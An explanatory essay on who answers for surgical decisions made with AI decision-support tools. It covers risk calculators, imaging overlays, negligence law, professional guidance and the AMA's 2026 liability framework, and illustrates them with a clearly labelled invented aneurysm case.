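# Accountability and transparency when AI assists surgical treatment decisions

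## How AI enters a surgical decision, and who is involved

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction, a measurement, an image marking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Surgeons use such tools when deciding whether to operate, when choosing between operations and, more recently, while operating. Many of the tools rely on machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote. If a patient comes to harm after a decision made with such a tool, somebody may have to explain the decision, take the blame for it or pay for it. How well they can do that depends partly on what anyone can find out about the software.

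### From the clinic to the operating table

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling in the body's largest artery that may burst. Surgeons can repair it before it bursts, often by passing a fabric-covered metal frame (a stent-graft) up through the arteries of the groin, or they can monitor it with repeated scans instead.

The surgeon first needs an estimate of how dangerous the operation would be for this patient. One source is the Surgical Risk Calculator, a public web page. According to the American College of Surgeons' *About the ACS Risk Calculator*, the user enters 20 facts about the patient, such as age, body mass index and high blood pressure, along with the code of the planned procedure. The calculator then estimates the chances of 19 outcomes within 30 days, including death, pneumonia and discharge to a nursing home. Cohen, Liu and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm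 for it on 80% of 5,020,713 patient records and used the other 20% to check the results. The tool is currently in use, and the College last updated its parameters in April 2026.

Several details of this calculator matter for accountability. If the surgeon does not know an answer, the field stays at its default, usually "No", so a missing fact about an illness counts as the absence of that illness. The American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a button that lets the surgeon use their own judgment to raise every predicted risk by one or two standard deviations, for dangers that the inputs do not capture. The College's *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* disclaims responsibility for medical decisions based on the estimates. It also forbids hospitals to build the calculator into their record systems or automate it, so a person has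 to enter the data by hand.

The result is an estimate, not advice. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* that a predicted mortality of 20% cannot rule out an operation until someone compares it with the risk of not operating, the other treatments and what the patient wants. This comparison is difficult for an aneurysm because the calculator covers only 30 days, while the risk of rupture lasts for years. The surgeon has to compare the two risks without the tool's help.

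AI also enters surgical decisions through scans. Cydar EV, also sold as Cydar Maps, is a cloud-based planning tool for aneurysm repair. It uses a CT scan to produce a three-dimensional model of the vessels, measurements for choosing the stent-graft, and an operative plan. During the operation, it overlays the planned anatomy on the live X-ray. ISRCTN's *Comparing x-ray to artificial intelligence guidance in keyhole aortic aneurysm surgery* (2021), a trial registry entry, describes ARIA, a randomised trial that enrolled 364 patients and had a completion date of November 2025. Its main measure is procedure time, and deaths within 30 days are a secondary measure. Every patient had already qualified for repair, so the trial cannot show whether the tool improves the decision to operate. The product is still current, and Cydar Medical's *Latest News* includes a March 2026 announcement of extra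 planning features.

*Use of an artificial intelligence-driven software device to assist endovascular repair* (van Schaik, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons in Tilburg, the Netherlands, used the overlay to treat a ruptured aneurysm. The patient, a man of 69, was stable enough to wait the 25 to 30 minutes that the software needed. The software lined up the overlay with the bones of his spine. After the first injection of contrast dye, the surgeons shifted the overlay slightly to match the openings of the kidney arteries. They left the rest uncorrected, so wires and catheters appeared on the screen outside the vessels they were in. This did no harm, because the team knew which part of the overlay to rely on. The surgeons warn that the overlay may be inaccurate where a rupture has badly distorted the vessels or the original scan is poor.

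Planning software can also influence which operation a patient gets. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a chest surgery study in which ten surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without AI-built 3D models of the anatomy. The surgeons made 35% fewer errors in choosing the procedure when they had the models. In a separate comparison of 1,197 lung patients, operations went to plan more often with such models, but patient outcomes were largely the same.

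Many hospitals then take the case to a multidisciplinary team, a group of specialists from different fields who decide on treatment together. A language model, software that generates text, can condense years of notes, scan reports and blood results into a summary for that meeting. The evidence is thinnest for this use, and no product is as well established as the College's calculator. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, a review from September 2026, calls prospective evaluation of AI in colorectal cancer meetings "very limited", but it cites a study across several cancers in which AI input during live meetings refined 10.3% of final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. A summary would influence the team less visibly. For example, if it leaves out two recent falls and weight loss, the team may never discuss the patient's frailty.

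The closest working example in the review is a Danish model that predicts the risk of death within a year of colorectal cancer surgery and sorts patients into four groups, each with its own package of care around the operation. Danish clinicians used it for 194 patients, of whom 19.1% had severe complications, compared with 28.0% of patients under standard care. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could account for some of the difference.

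The newest tools are live overlays, which interpret the camera picture during the operation. They are still largely experimental, whereas risk scores are established tools built on millions of records. In May 2026 surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery in London removed a tumour of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain, with software that marks nearby structures on the live video. The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* reported it that August. The research paper, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, covers six patients. The system ran in four of the operations and failed before the other two began because of a fault on rebooting. The team saw no complications from the AI, but four patients provide only weak evidence of safety and no evidence of benefit. Another overlay,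 Eureka, colours tissues on the screen during bowel surgery. The Independent's *UK-first operation uses AI tool dubbed an ‘extra helping arm’* (2026) reported its first use outside Japan in June 2026.

### The parties

The surgeon recommends the operation and performs it with a team of anaesthetists, nurses, assistants and trainees. Specialists at the multidisciplinary meeting are also involved before the operation. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, as still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. It also warns that advice from an AI model could leave a team unsure who is in charge.

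The hospital chooses the tool, or lets staff use it, and arranges their training. Some hospitals have an oversight committee select and monitor AI tools. A hospital can also compare a tool's predictions with what happened to several hundred patients, which a single surgeon can rarely do.

The developer selects the data, builds and tests the model, and writes the documentation. It may be a company, like Cydar Medical, or a professional body, like the American College of Surgeons. The regulator decides whether the product may be sold as a medical device and what evidence that requires. Interventional News' *Cydar Medical and King’s College London initiate randomised controlled trial* notes that Cydar's software has a European CE mark and a 510(k) clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Neither the mark nor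 the clearance establishes whether the software suits a particular patient.

The patient supplies much of the history that goes into a risk score, and can refuse. Leivaditis and colleagues treat this authority as something nobody else can take over. They also doubt that the label "decision support" shows how much power a tool has. Software that only advises may still determine which options the team considers, or whether anyone regards the patient as a candidate for surgery, particularly where clinicians habitually defer to it or the hospital makes it hard to depart from its output.

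### Answering for a decision, and knowing about the tool

People often use "responsible" to mean different things. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those affected, and to accept the consequences. A person is morally responsible for an action if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. On the usual view, this requires that they had control over the action and knew, or could have known, what they were doing. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm.

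One of these can easily apply without another. A surgeon who did everything reasonable cannot fairly be blamed when the patient dies, but still owes the family an explanation. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake that no manager knew about. A careless surgeon whose patient recovered fully may deserve blame without owing anyone money. Liability is the least settled of the three where AI is concerned. Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, calls the question unresolved and gives as an example TruDi, a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery.

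Transparency, the availability of information about a tool, also has several parts. The first is whether the surgeon used the tool, which a patient may not know. The second is how the developer tested it, including on which patients, with what results, and whether people like this patient were among them. The third is explainability, or information about why the tool gave a particular output. This is hard to get from an opaque model (a "black box") because people cannot follow its route from input to output. The fourth is a record of what the tool did in a given case, including the version, the data entered, the output and who saw it.

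Having one of these does not guarantee the others. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unveiling the Algorithm* that a model's workings can be fully transparent even though the model is poorly validated or biased. Knowing that age and kidney function raised a patient's score is of little use if the developer never checked the scores against deaths in patients of that age. The record of the individual case is also easy to neglect. The College changed its calculator's parameters in April 2026, so a patient's estimated risk might have differed between March and May, and an investigator would need to know which version the surgeon had used.

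Even for the London pituitary system, published descriptions differ on who looks at the display. According to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah, the display is on tablets facing trainees and nurses rather than the lead surgeon. According to a Pituitary Foundation article co-written by one of the operating surgeons, the surgeon switches it on with a foot pedal. The set-up may have changed between operations. But after an injury, one of the first things to establish would be whether the surgeon was looking at the overlay.

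### An invented case: the aneurysm patient

The following case is fictional, and its figures describe no real tool.

A frail woman of 78 has an aortic aneurysm. A risk tool estimates her chance of dying from elective (planned) repair at 3%, but the true risk for frail patients like her is 12%. Watching the aneurysm instead carries a 6% risk of fatal rupture over her remaining life expectancy. The surgeon relies on the 3% estimate and operates, and she dies.

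The usual rule, as a registry entry on MedPath puts it, is to offer elective repair when the risk of rupture exceeds the risk of surgery. With the tool's figure the rule favours operating, because 3 is less than 6. With the true figure it favours watching, because 12 is more than 6. Over a hundred such patients, the surgeon would expect repair to prevent three deaths, and it would in fact cause six more than watching would. The mistake reverses the choice only because 6% lies between the two estimates. Had the true risk been 5%, the tool would still have been wrong, but the surgeon would have been right to operate. (The comparison is simplified. A death from surgery comes at once and a rupture perhaps years later, and a patient could reasonably care about that.)

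A tool can go wrong in this way and still look accurate. Suppose one patient in ten is frail and has a 12% risk of dying, while the other nine each have a 2% risk. Software that ignored frailty and gave everyone the average risk of 3% would predict the total number of deaths correctly but understate the risk to frail patients by a factor of four. Rules that don't use software can have a similar weakness. The same registry entry notes that the usual threshold for repair, a diameter of 5.5 cm, comes from trials in which only 4% of the patients were women, although women have four times men's risk of rupture and almost double their risk of dying in surgery.

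Her death alone does not show that the tool was wrong either, since three patients in a hundred would die even if it were right. Detecting the error requires a series of patients. Among 50 frail patients, the tool would predict one or two deaths, but about six would occur.

In the basic version of the case, nobody has noticed or documented this pattern. But the surgeon can see that the patient is frail, and accepting the 3% anyway may be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

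Three variants keep the same patient, figures and outcome, and change only who knew what. In the hospital variant, the hospital had already seen the tool fail in frail patients, but the surgeon did not know about those failures. In the developer variant, the developer knew of the weakness and left it out of the documentation, so neither the hospital nor the surgeon could have read about it. In the surgeon variant, the surgeon ignored a printed warning that the tool underestimates risk in frail patients.

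## The view that the operating surgeon answers for the decision

Traditionally, the operating surgeon answers for the decision, whatever software they consulted. If the aneurysm patient dies, her family can ask one named person why she had the operation. The surgeon may cite the tool's 3% figure as part of the explanation, but must personally explain the rest.

### Why the duty stays with the surgeon

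Part of the case rests on what the surgeon can see. A risk calculator works from the facts that somebody types in, while the surgeon watches the patient walk into the clinic and hears that she no longer leaves the house alone. Only a person who has both the estimate and the patient in front of them can notice that the two do not fit. Some regulators require this kind of first-hand judgment. The Oregon Medical Board's *Care of the Surgical Patient* calls for "an independent diagnosis by the operating surgeon" and a further evaluation immediately before the procedure. (The rule covers diagnosis. In the aneurysm case the diagnosis was right and the estimate of surgical risk was wrong, so a surgeon could obey the rule to the letter and still make the mistake.)

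The surgeon is also responsible for the patient's consent. Under the principles of the American College of Surgeons, the surgeon must ensure that the discussion takes place and document it, although someone else may collect the signature. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Good Surgical Practice* (2025) lets another person obtain consent, but only one with suitable training and enough knowledge of the risks and alternatives. The aneurysm patient therefore hears "3%" from a clinician, and she agrees to surgery partly because she trusts that clinician. Opaque software makes the duty to obtain consent harder to fulfil but does not remove it. In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) discuss a hypothetical patient whose surgeon proposes an AI-assisted robotic operation. They conclude that the surgeon cannot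 know exactly how the technology works and must tell the patient so.

A surgeon can refuse the tool's advice, and most doctors expect that they would if they disagreed with it. Pulse Today, a magazine for British general practitioners, cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgment in that situation. The survey gives limited support to the view that the surgeon answers for the decision, because the doctors were predicting their own behaviour and the question assumed that they had already noticed a disagreement. A surgeon who never forms a separate estimate has nothing to compare with the tool's estimate.

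An incorrect AI output harms nobody until someone acts on it, and an operation cannot simply be undone. The surgeon performs the last voluntary act before the harm and so has the last chance to prevent it.

On this view, a surgeon can delegate tasks to software but not the duty to answer for the result. Surgeons also delegate tasks to trainees, but a trainee can explain what happened, apologise and face discipline, and software can do none of this. If the surgeon's duty passed to the software, nobody in the room would hold it. Lawyers use "non-delegable duty" more narrowly, for a duty that an institution cannot fulfil just by hiring a competent contractor. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court included patients among the people to whom an institution may owe such a duty. In that legal sense, the hospital is a more natural holder of the duty than the surgeon, so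 the argument about surgeons is mainly moral and professional.

Having one surgeon answer for the decision is also practical, because several parties contributed to the aneurysm decision and a family that had to approach each of them might get several partial answers. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, Jacobs (2026) recalls when one surgeon examined the patient, operated, reported the result and provided the aftercare. Jacobs, a trauma surgeon who has also undergone major surgery, credits this continuity with fostering trust and accountability, and worries that shift work, electronic records and robotics are eroding it. The family needs a named surgeon who is obliged to find answers, even if that surgeon does not know everything about the software.

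### What colleges and regulators require

Much of the professional guidance on this subject was a response to problems between people. The American College of Surgeons' *Statements on Principles* (2016) hold the primary surgeon "personally responsible for the patient's welfare throughout the operation". The College released this statement after news stories about surgeons who began a second operation before completing the first (American Hospital Association, 2016). The concern then was the surgeon's absence. With AI decision support the surgeon is present, but part of the judgment behind the operation may have come from the AI system.

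*Good Surgical Practice*, published by the Royal College of Surgeons of England, does not mention AI either. It tells surgeons to take "full responsibility for the management of patients admitted under your name" and to make sure patients know who is responsible for their care. It also warns about "diffusion of responsibility", in which each member of a team assumes somebody else is handling a problem. The College holds that shared or corporate responsibility must not reduce the surgeon's own. The code has no statutory force, but people judging a surgeon's performance may use it.

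Other bodies have applied the same idea to AI directly. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, holds them "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI" in *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*. The Medical Council of New Zealand takes the same position in *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*, and adds that the doctor should be satisfied that the tool is safe and suitable for the patient. That condition is demanding, because to meet it for the aneurysm patient, the surgeon would need to know how the tool performs in frail people. When Ireland's surgical college launched its report on AI, its president spoke of "the continued central role of the surgeon in clinical decision-making" (RCSI, 2026).

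None of these bodies claims that the surgeon is the only one responsible. The General Medical Council expects whoever created, tested or updated a tool, including developers and employers, to remain responsible for that part of the work once the tool is in use. The statements also do not define "responsible", so a surgeon could accept a duty to explain the decision while disputing any liability to pay. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025) acknowledges that there is no robust regulatory framework for dividing responsibility between the technology and the surgeon. The document concerns surgical robots, but the College's code requires surgeons who use them to take full responsibility.

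Individual surgeons also state a firm principle but are unsure how to apply it. In the column *AI Avalanche Is Forcing Healthcare to Reimagine Future of Surgery*, Jacobs (2026) writes that a surgeon's responsibility is always to the patient and not to the algorithm. Jacobs also asks whether the manufacturer, the software, the hospital or the surgeon is responsible when something goes badly wrong, but does not answer the question.

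### Negligence and the four combinations

Negligence law gives this view much of its practical force. A patient who sues must usually show that the clinician owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care expected of a reasonable clinician in the same position, and thereby caused the harm. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the practice as proper (*Bolam*, 1957) and whether that opinion withstands logical scrutiny (*Bolitho*, 1997). American courts have traditionally looked to what doctors customarily do.

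Either way, the court compares a clinician with other clinicians. The software has no legal duty of care to the patient, so its error matters in a claim against the surgeon only as one of the circumstances in which the surgeon acted. The court would ask whether a reasonable surgeon would have relied on the 3% figure for this patient.

The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen examined doctors' liability in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In their analysis, liability depends on whether the doctor followed the tool's advice, whether the advice was right, and whether it agreed with standard care.

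| What the doctor does | If the advice matches standard care | If the advice departs from standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Follows wrong advice | Injury, but no liability | Injury and liability |
| Rejects correct advice | Injury and liability | Injury, but no liability |
| Rejects wrong advice | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

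The doctor is liable in only two of the eight outcomes, those in which the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was harmed. The patient is harmed when the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects correct advice, but a doctor who kept to standard care has a defence in either case. Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the legally safest way to use medical AI is to confirm what the doctor already planned to do. This limits the tool's value, since it can improve on usual practice only when it recommends something else. They also expected the standard of care to change as AI became part of ordinary practice.

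The protection for customary care may be weakening. Aaron, Robertson and colleagues (2025) discuss a restatement of malpractice law by the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts without binding them, in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*. The restatement moves away from strict reliance on medical custom. Where courts follow it, a surgeon who rejected correct but unusual advice could no longer count on custom as a complete defence.

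In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) insist that AI "does not transfer clinical responsibility from the surgeon to the algorithm". They expect surgeons to have to document AI's role in a decision and justify departing from its advice, as well as from accepted standards. If the advice and the standard conflict, the surgeon will have to justify either choice. Following AI advice does not guarantee protection from liability. Pulse Today warns general practitioners that they may be liable for a decision based on inaccurate AI advice, and that reasoning is not specific to general practice.

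The aneurysm case does not fit neatly into the table, because the tool gave an estimate but no recommendation, and standard care can be described in two ways. If standard care means offering repair once the risk of rupture exceeds the risk of surgery, the surgeon followed it using the best figure available and is probably not liable. If it means judging this patient's fitness for surgery, a surgeon who could see that she was frail and still accepted a figure of 3% may have fallen short. Expert witnesses for the two sides would probably disagree about which description is correct.

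The table also assumes that a correct choice leaves the patient unharmed. With risk estimates, patients can die in all four combinations:

- **Following a correct estimate.** A fitter patient really does have a 3% risk, and the surgeon operates. Three in a hundred such patients die although nobody made a mistake.
- **Following a wrong estimate.** This is the original case. Twelve in a hundred die from surgery, when watching would have cost six lives.
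- **Rejecting a correct estimate.** The surgeon refuses to operate on the fitter patient. If her risk of rupture is also 6%, watching costs three more lives per hundred than surgery.
- **Rejecting a wrong estimate.** The surgeon distrusts the 3% and watches the frail patient. This halves her risk of death, but six in a hundred such patients still die of a rupture.

Each of the six families in the last group could obtain a record showing that the software put the risk of surgery at 3% and the surgeon declined to operate. The surgeon would then have to defend a good decision against that record. Had the surgeon operated and the patient died, the same record would have helped the surgeon's defence. A surgeon who fears being sued therefore has a reason to follow the software's estimate, even though operating is the more dangerous choice for this patient. The strength of this incentive depends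 on how courts and juries treat such records.

### Blame without control

Critics object that people can be blamed under this arrangement for things they barely controlled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can likewise absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

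One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. A control-room light showed that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on them, although they had not designed the display. The aneurysm surgeon is in a similar position, because the tool's 3% is the average for patients with certain recorded characteristics but is easy to read as the risk for the woman in the clinic.

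Surgeons have made the same complaint about their own position. In *Ethical Concerns Grow as AI Takes on Greater Decision-Making Role*, AlHasan (2023) observes that the primary surgeon is the first person questioned after an error. AlHasan finds it unreasonable for the surgeon to bear full responsibility for errors that AI caused, but equally implausible to penalise programmers for every complication in every hospital. AlHasan therefore proposes that the parties share responsibility, but does not specify how they should divide it. BJS Academy, an educational site for surgeons, notes the tension in keeping surgeons responsible for AI-informed decisions when many of the systems are opaque.

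A contract can increase a surgeon's liability. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, advises its members to be cautious about agreeing to indemnify AI suppliers. A surgeon who signed such a clause could end up paying for a claim that was really about the supplier's product. Radiologists are also uneasy about liability, and the Royal College of Radiologists called for a national deliberation on it in *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare*, published in January 2026. The concern probably applies with more force to risk scores, because a surgeon cannot check a 12% risk of death by looking at the patient, whereas a radiologist can look again at the image that the software marked.

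How much control a surgeon has depends on the tool. Vaishya and Vaish contrast a navigation system, which can show where an implant is, with an AI system that may recommend where it should be. The surgeon can check the position against the patient's anatomy, but can assess the recommendation only by working out their own answer. The surgeons in Tilburg could see on the screen that part of their overlay was off, but a surgeon can't see from a single case that a mortality estimate is wrong.

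American courts dealt with a related problem long before AI. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), Pennsylvania's highest court compared the surgeon to a ship's captain and held that the surgeon could be liable for the negligence of an assistant employed by the hospital. Many courts later narrowed or abandoned this doctrine, partly because surgeons do not control everything that nurses and anaesthetists do. That history supports the critics because courts adjusted surgeons' liability once they took a more realistic view of how much surgeons control.

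Defenders of the traditional view reply that accepting a tool is a choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we still blame them because they chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because it traces responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier act that the person controlled. The surgeon may not have been able to correct the model, but could have asked whether it took frailty into account, sought a colleague's opinion or set the estimate aside. Someone using the American College of Surgeons' calculator can even raise the predicted risk by hand.

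The reply holds only to the extent that the surgeon's choice was free and informed. The drunk driver knows that alcohol impairs driving, but a surgeon who adopts a generally accurate tool has no comparable warning, and may have had little say if the hospital expects everyone to use it. The General Medical Council tells doctors to work within their competence and to raise concerns about a system that may endanger patients, but a doctor can raise a concern only after noticing something wrong.

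In the basic aneurysm case, the surgeon could see that the patient was frail, so accepting the 3% without asking about frailty looks like a failing. It is less clear that the surgeon is to blame for her death. If a careful surgeon would have raised the estimate from 3% to 5%, it would still have been below the 6% risk of rupture, and the careful surgeon would have operated too. The failure to ask changed the outcome only if a reasonable surgeon would have more than doubled the estimate. Many surgeons might well do so for a frail woman of 78, but that would need evidence, and nobody could work out the size of the tool's error at the bedside.

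The three variants separate the two positions more clearly. If the surgeon ignored a printed warning that the tool underestimates risk in frail patients, the defenders are right, because the surgeon had the relevant fact and the power to act on it. In the hospital and developer variants, the surgeon knew and did the same things as in the basic case, so it would be strange to blame the surgeon any more or less. But someone else now had the missing information. Elish's objection is strongest here, because a rule under which only the surgeon answers would treat all three variants alike, even when the developer had left a known weakness out of the documentation.

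The objection is much weaker against the duty to explain. The Royal College of Surgeons of England tells surgeons to inform patients promptly of significant harm and to apologise, and does not treat an apology as an admission of legal liability. The aneurysm surgeon can tell the family which estimate they used, why they trusted it and what they failed to ask, whether or not the surgeon deserves the blame. In the developer variant, however, the surgeon cannot give a complete explanation, because only the developer knows that the weakness had already been discovered.

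## The view that developers and hospitals should answer for what they control

In the developer variant, the people who could complete the surgeon's explanation are employees of the company that built the tool. Some doctors, lawyers and economists conclude that such companies should also answer for the harm. In their view, responsibility belongs with whoever could best have foreseen and prevented the harm. For consent and the examination of the patient, that is the surgeon. The developer is better placed to get the risk estimate right, and the hospital decides whether to use the tool in the clinic.

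### Who could have noticed the error

The economic version of this principle comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for charging the cost of an accident to the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will usually choose to prevent the harm rather than pay for it, while someone who cannot prevent it will pay without changing anything.

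The aneurysm case shows that some parties can detect a tool's error much more easily than others. Suppose a surgeon operates on five frail patients a year. At their true risk of 12%, the chance that all five survive is 0.88 to the fifth power, or about 53%, so in most years the surgeon sees nothing wrong. A hospital that reviews 50 such patients is much more likely to notice. It would see four or more deaths about 87% of the time at the true risk, but only about 6% of the time if the tool were right. The developer can pool results from many hospitals, and could have compared predictions with deaths among frail patients before releasing the tool. The developer can also correct the tool for every hospital at once.

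The principle therefore distinguishes variants that a surgeon-only rule treats alike. The hospital and the developer are each responsible in the variant where they withheld what they knew, and the surgeon is still responsible for ignoring a printed warning. In the basic case nobody knew about the weakness, so the principle has to count what each party would have learned by looking. Otherwise a developer could best avoid responsibility by never testing its tool on frail patients. Under this reading, the developer has much of the responsibility in the basic case, and the surgeon has some because he or she could see how frail the woman was.

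### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, has adopted this principle. It argues that accountability should lie with the party best positioned to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or limit harm, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). On 29 October 2026 the AMA released a framework that applies the idea to clinical AI in general. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) explains that the framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to stand between the software and the patient when so much of the software's development and deployment is outside their control.

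About two weeks later, the AMA called on lawmakers to put the principle into law (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). It wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, health system, insurer or technology vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

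The developer writes the instructions, so it can shape what counts as using the tool "as intended". A company could state that the clinician must verify every estimate independently. A surgeon who relied on the 3% figure would then have misused the tool and would lose the legal protection. Developers already use similar wording in their contracts. In an Alabama case over a heart-screening tool, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A law based on the AMA's position would need to account for whether a busy surgeon could realistically follow the instructions.

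Under an earlier and stricter AMA policy on required tools, reported in Nashville Medical News, whoever mandates the use of AI "must be assigned all applicable liability". The reasoning is that a doctor who had no choice about using a tool should not be liable for its mistakes. That is fair, but a hospital can require a surgeon to consult a tool without requiring the surgeon to follow it. If the aneurysm surgeon had to enter the patient's details but could disregard the answer, the mandate explains why the 3% was on the screen but not why the surgeon accepted it. The rule is more convincing where a hospital also demands a written justification for every departure from the tool, or makes appointments too short for the surgeon to write one. Such pressure may never appear in a policy document, and a surgeon would have trouble proving it.

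The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors, so it has an interest in how liability is assigned. In a document on the White House's AI action plan, it says it supports efforts to limit physician liability for AI errors. *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, published by the AMA, records that the association also criticised a federal anti-discrimination rule for exposing physicians to penalties if they relied on tools that led to discriminatory harm. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies to keep clinical AI under physicians' oversight. There is some tension between insisting on making the final decision and asking for protection when that decision turns out to be wrong. The AMA can reply that physicians should oversee what they are able to check, and answer for that much. This position is coherent, but it gives less protection to a surgeon who overlooked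 a patient's visible frailty than to one misled by a hidden defect in the tool.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards would make the physician solely liable for harm, whereas the AMA favours shared liability. The boards license and discipline individual doctors, so their focus on the doctor is unsurprising. It did surprise Glenn Cohen, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of the four combinations. Cohen thought that some liability should fall on hospital systems that buy and implement AI poorly, and also pointed to developers. Cohen's agreement with the AMA is stronger support for its position than another AMA statement would be, because Cohen is not defending a profession's finances.

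### Contracts and insurance

Contracts can shift the cost of a claim through indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's framework criticizes such clauses in AI vendors' contracts.

The objection to them follows from Calabresi's principle. If 1,000 frail patients a year, spread over 20 hospitals, had aneurysm repair because of the mistaken 3% estimate, about 60 more of them would die, on the invented figures, than if their surgeons had watched the aneurysms instead. The developer could correct the model once, but if every hospital had promised to cover the developer's losses, the developer would save nothing in damages by doing so. A hospital with 50 of these patients would bear the cost of three extra deaths, but it couldn't repair the software. If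 it discovered the problem, it could only warn its surgeons or stop using the tool.

A hospital that takes on the developer's risk can demand a discount to compensate when it knows roughly how large the risk is. In the developer variant the hospital does not know, so it accepts the clause for too small a discount.

Vendors can also indemnify hospitals. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, slides from the nurses' insurer NSO, describes a buyer's market and advises purchasers to bargain for indemnification, adequate developer insurance and exemption from the disclaimers in a product's terms of use. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially where they use a client's data to improve models for other clients. A large hospital group can probably negotiate, but a surgeon in private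 practice who clicks "accept" on a web page cannot.

A developer that goes bankrupt can't keep a promise to pay, and many surgical AI companies are small. Compulsory insurance would leave money for the injured patient. It might also improve safety, because an insurer can charge more for a tool that has never been tested on frail patients. But insurers need claims data to set such prices, and they have very little for a new product. If they charge every developer the same premium, patients still get paid, but the premium gives developers no reason to be careful.

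Tanner describes one AI company, Doctronic, that already has malpractice insurance and is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah. The example shows that an insurer will cover at least a low-risk tool, but claims over prescription renewals are likely to be much smaller than claims over recommendations for major surgery.

### What hospitals and device makers reply

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the tools perform, arguing that opaque models make flaws hard to identify. This argument is weaker for risk scores, because a hospital can compare a model's predictions with the number of patients who died without seeing inside the model. In the hospital variant, the hospital found the problem this way. The argument is stronger for small hospitals, which may treat only a handful of frail aneurysm patients a year, and for tools whose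 correct output nobody records. For example, a hospital may never learn that a summary for the multidisciplinary team omitted two falls.

Hospitals already carry a good deal of liability. An employer usually pays for the negligence of its employees, so a British patient who sues over care in a public hospital normally sues the hospital's governing body. Many American surgeons are independent contractors, so a hospital's liability for its own failings matters more there. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost a leg after a doctor set his fracture in a cast that cut off the circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable for its own failings, including too little monitoring by trained nurses. Pennsylvania's highest court described a hospital's own duties more fully in *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), including maintaining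 safe and adequate equipment and enforcing rules that ensure good care.

Those duties can be applied to software with little change. A hospital that saw its risk tool fail in frail patients and kept using it without a warning looks much like one that knowingly kept a faulty monitor in theatre. The basic case is harder because the hospital had never checked the tool. Courts have yet to settle whether a reasonable hospital must audit a tool it bought in good faith, and the answer may depend on how many hospitals audit theirs.

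In practice, institutions already carry much of the burden. Tanner reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, said at a Newsweek summit that providers are still liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Anderson also described a "standoff" between health systems and the companies that build the most advanced models over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. Agents act with some independence, so the dispute applies only partly to a tool that just gives a surgeon an estimate.

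Device makers have concentrated on regulation. Their trade group, AdvaMed, is urging the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, Bettelheim writes. It also wants the agency to avoid post-release monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The second request seems reasonable, because a measuring tool and a tool that recommends operations do not need the same supervision, but finding out which products are risky requires monitoring.

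Each group proposes a division of responsibility that would reduce its own share. Doctors place responsibility on companies and hospitals, hospitals place it on developers, and developers write contracts that assign it to doctors. This self-interest is a reason, though not a refutation, to judge each proposal by whether it holds responsible those who could have prevented the harm.

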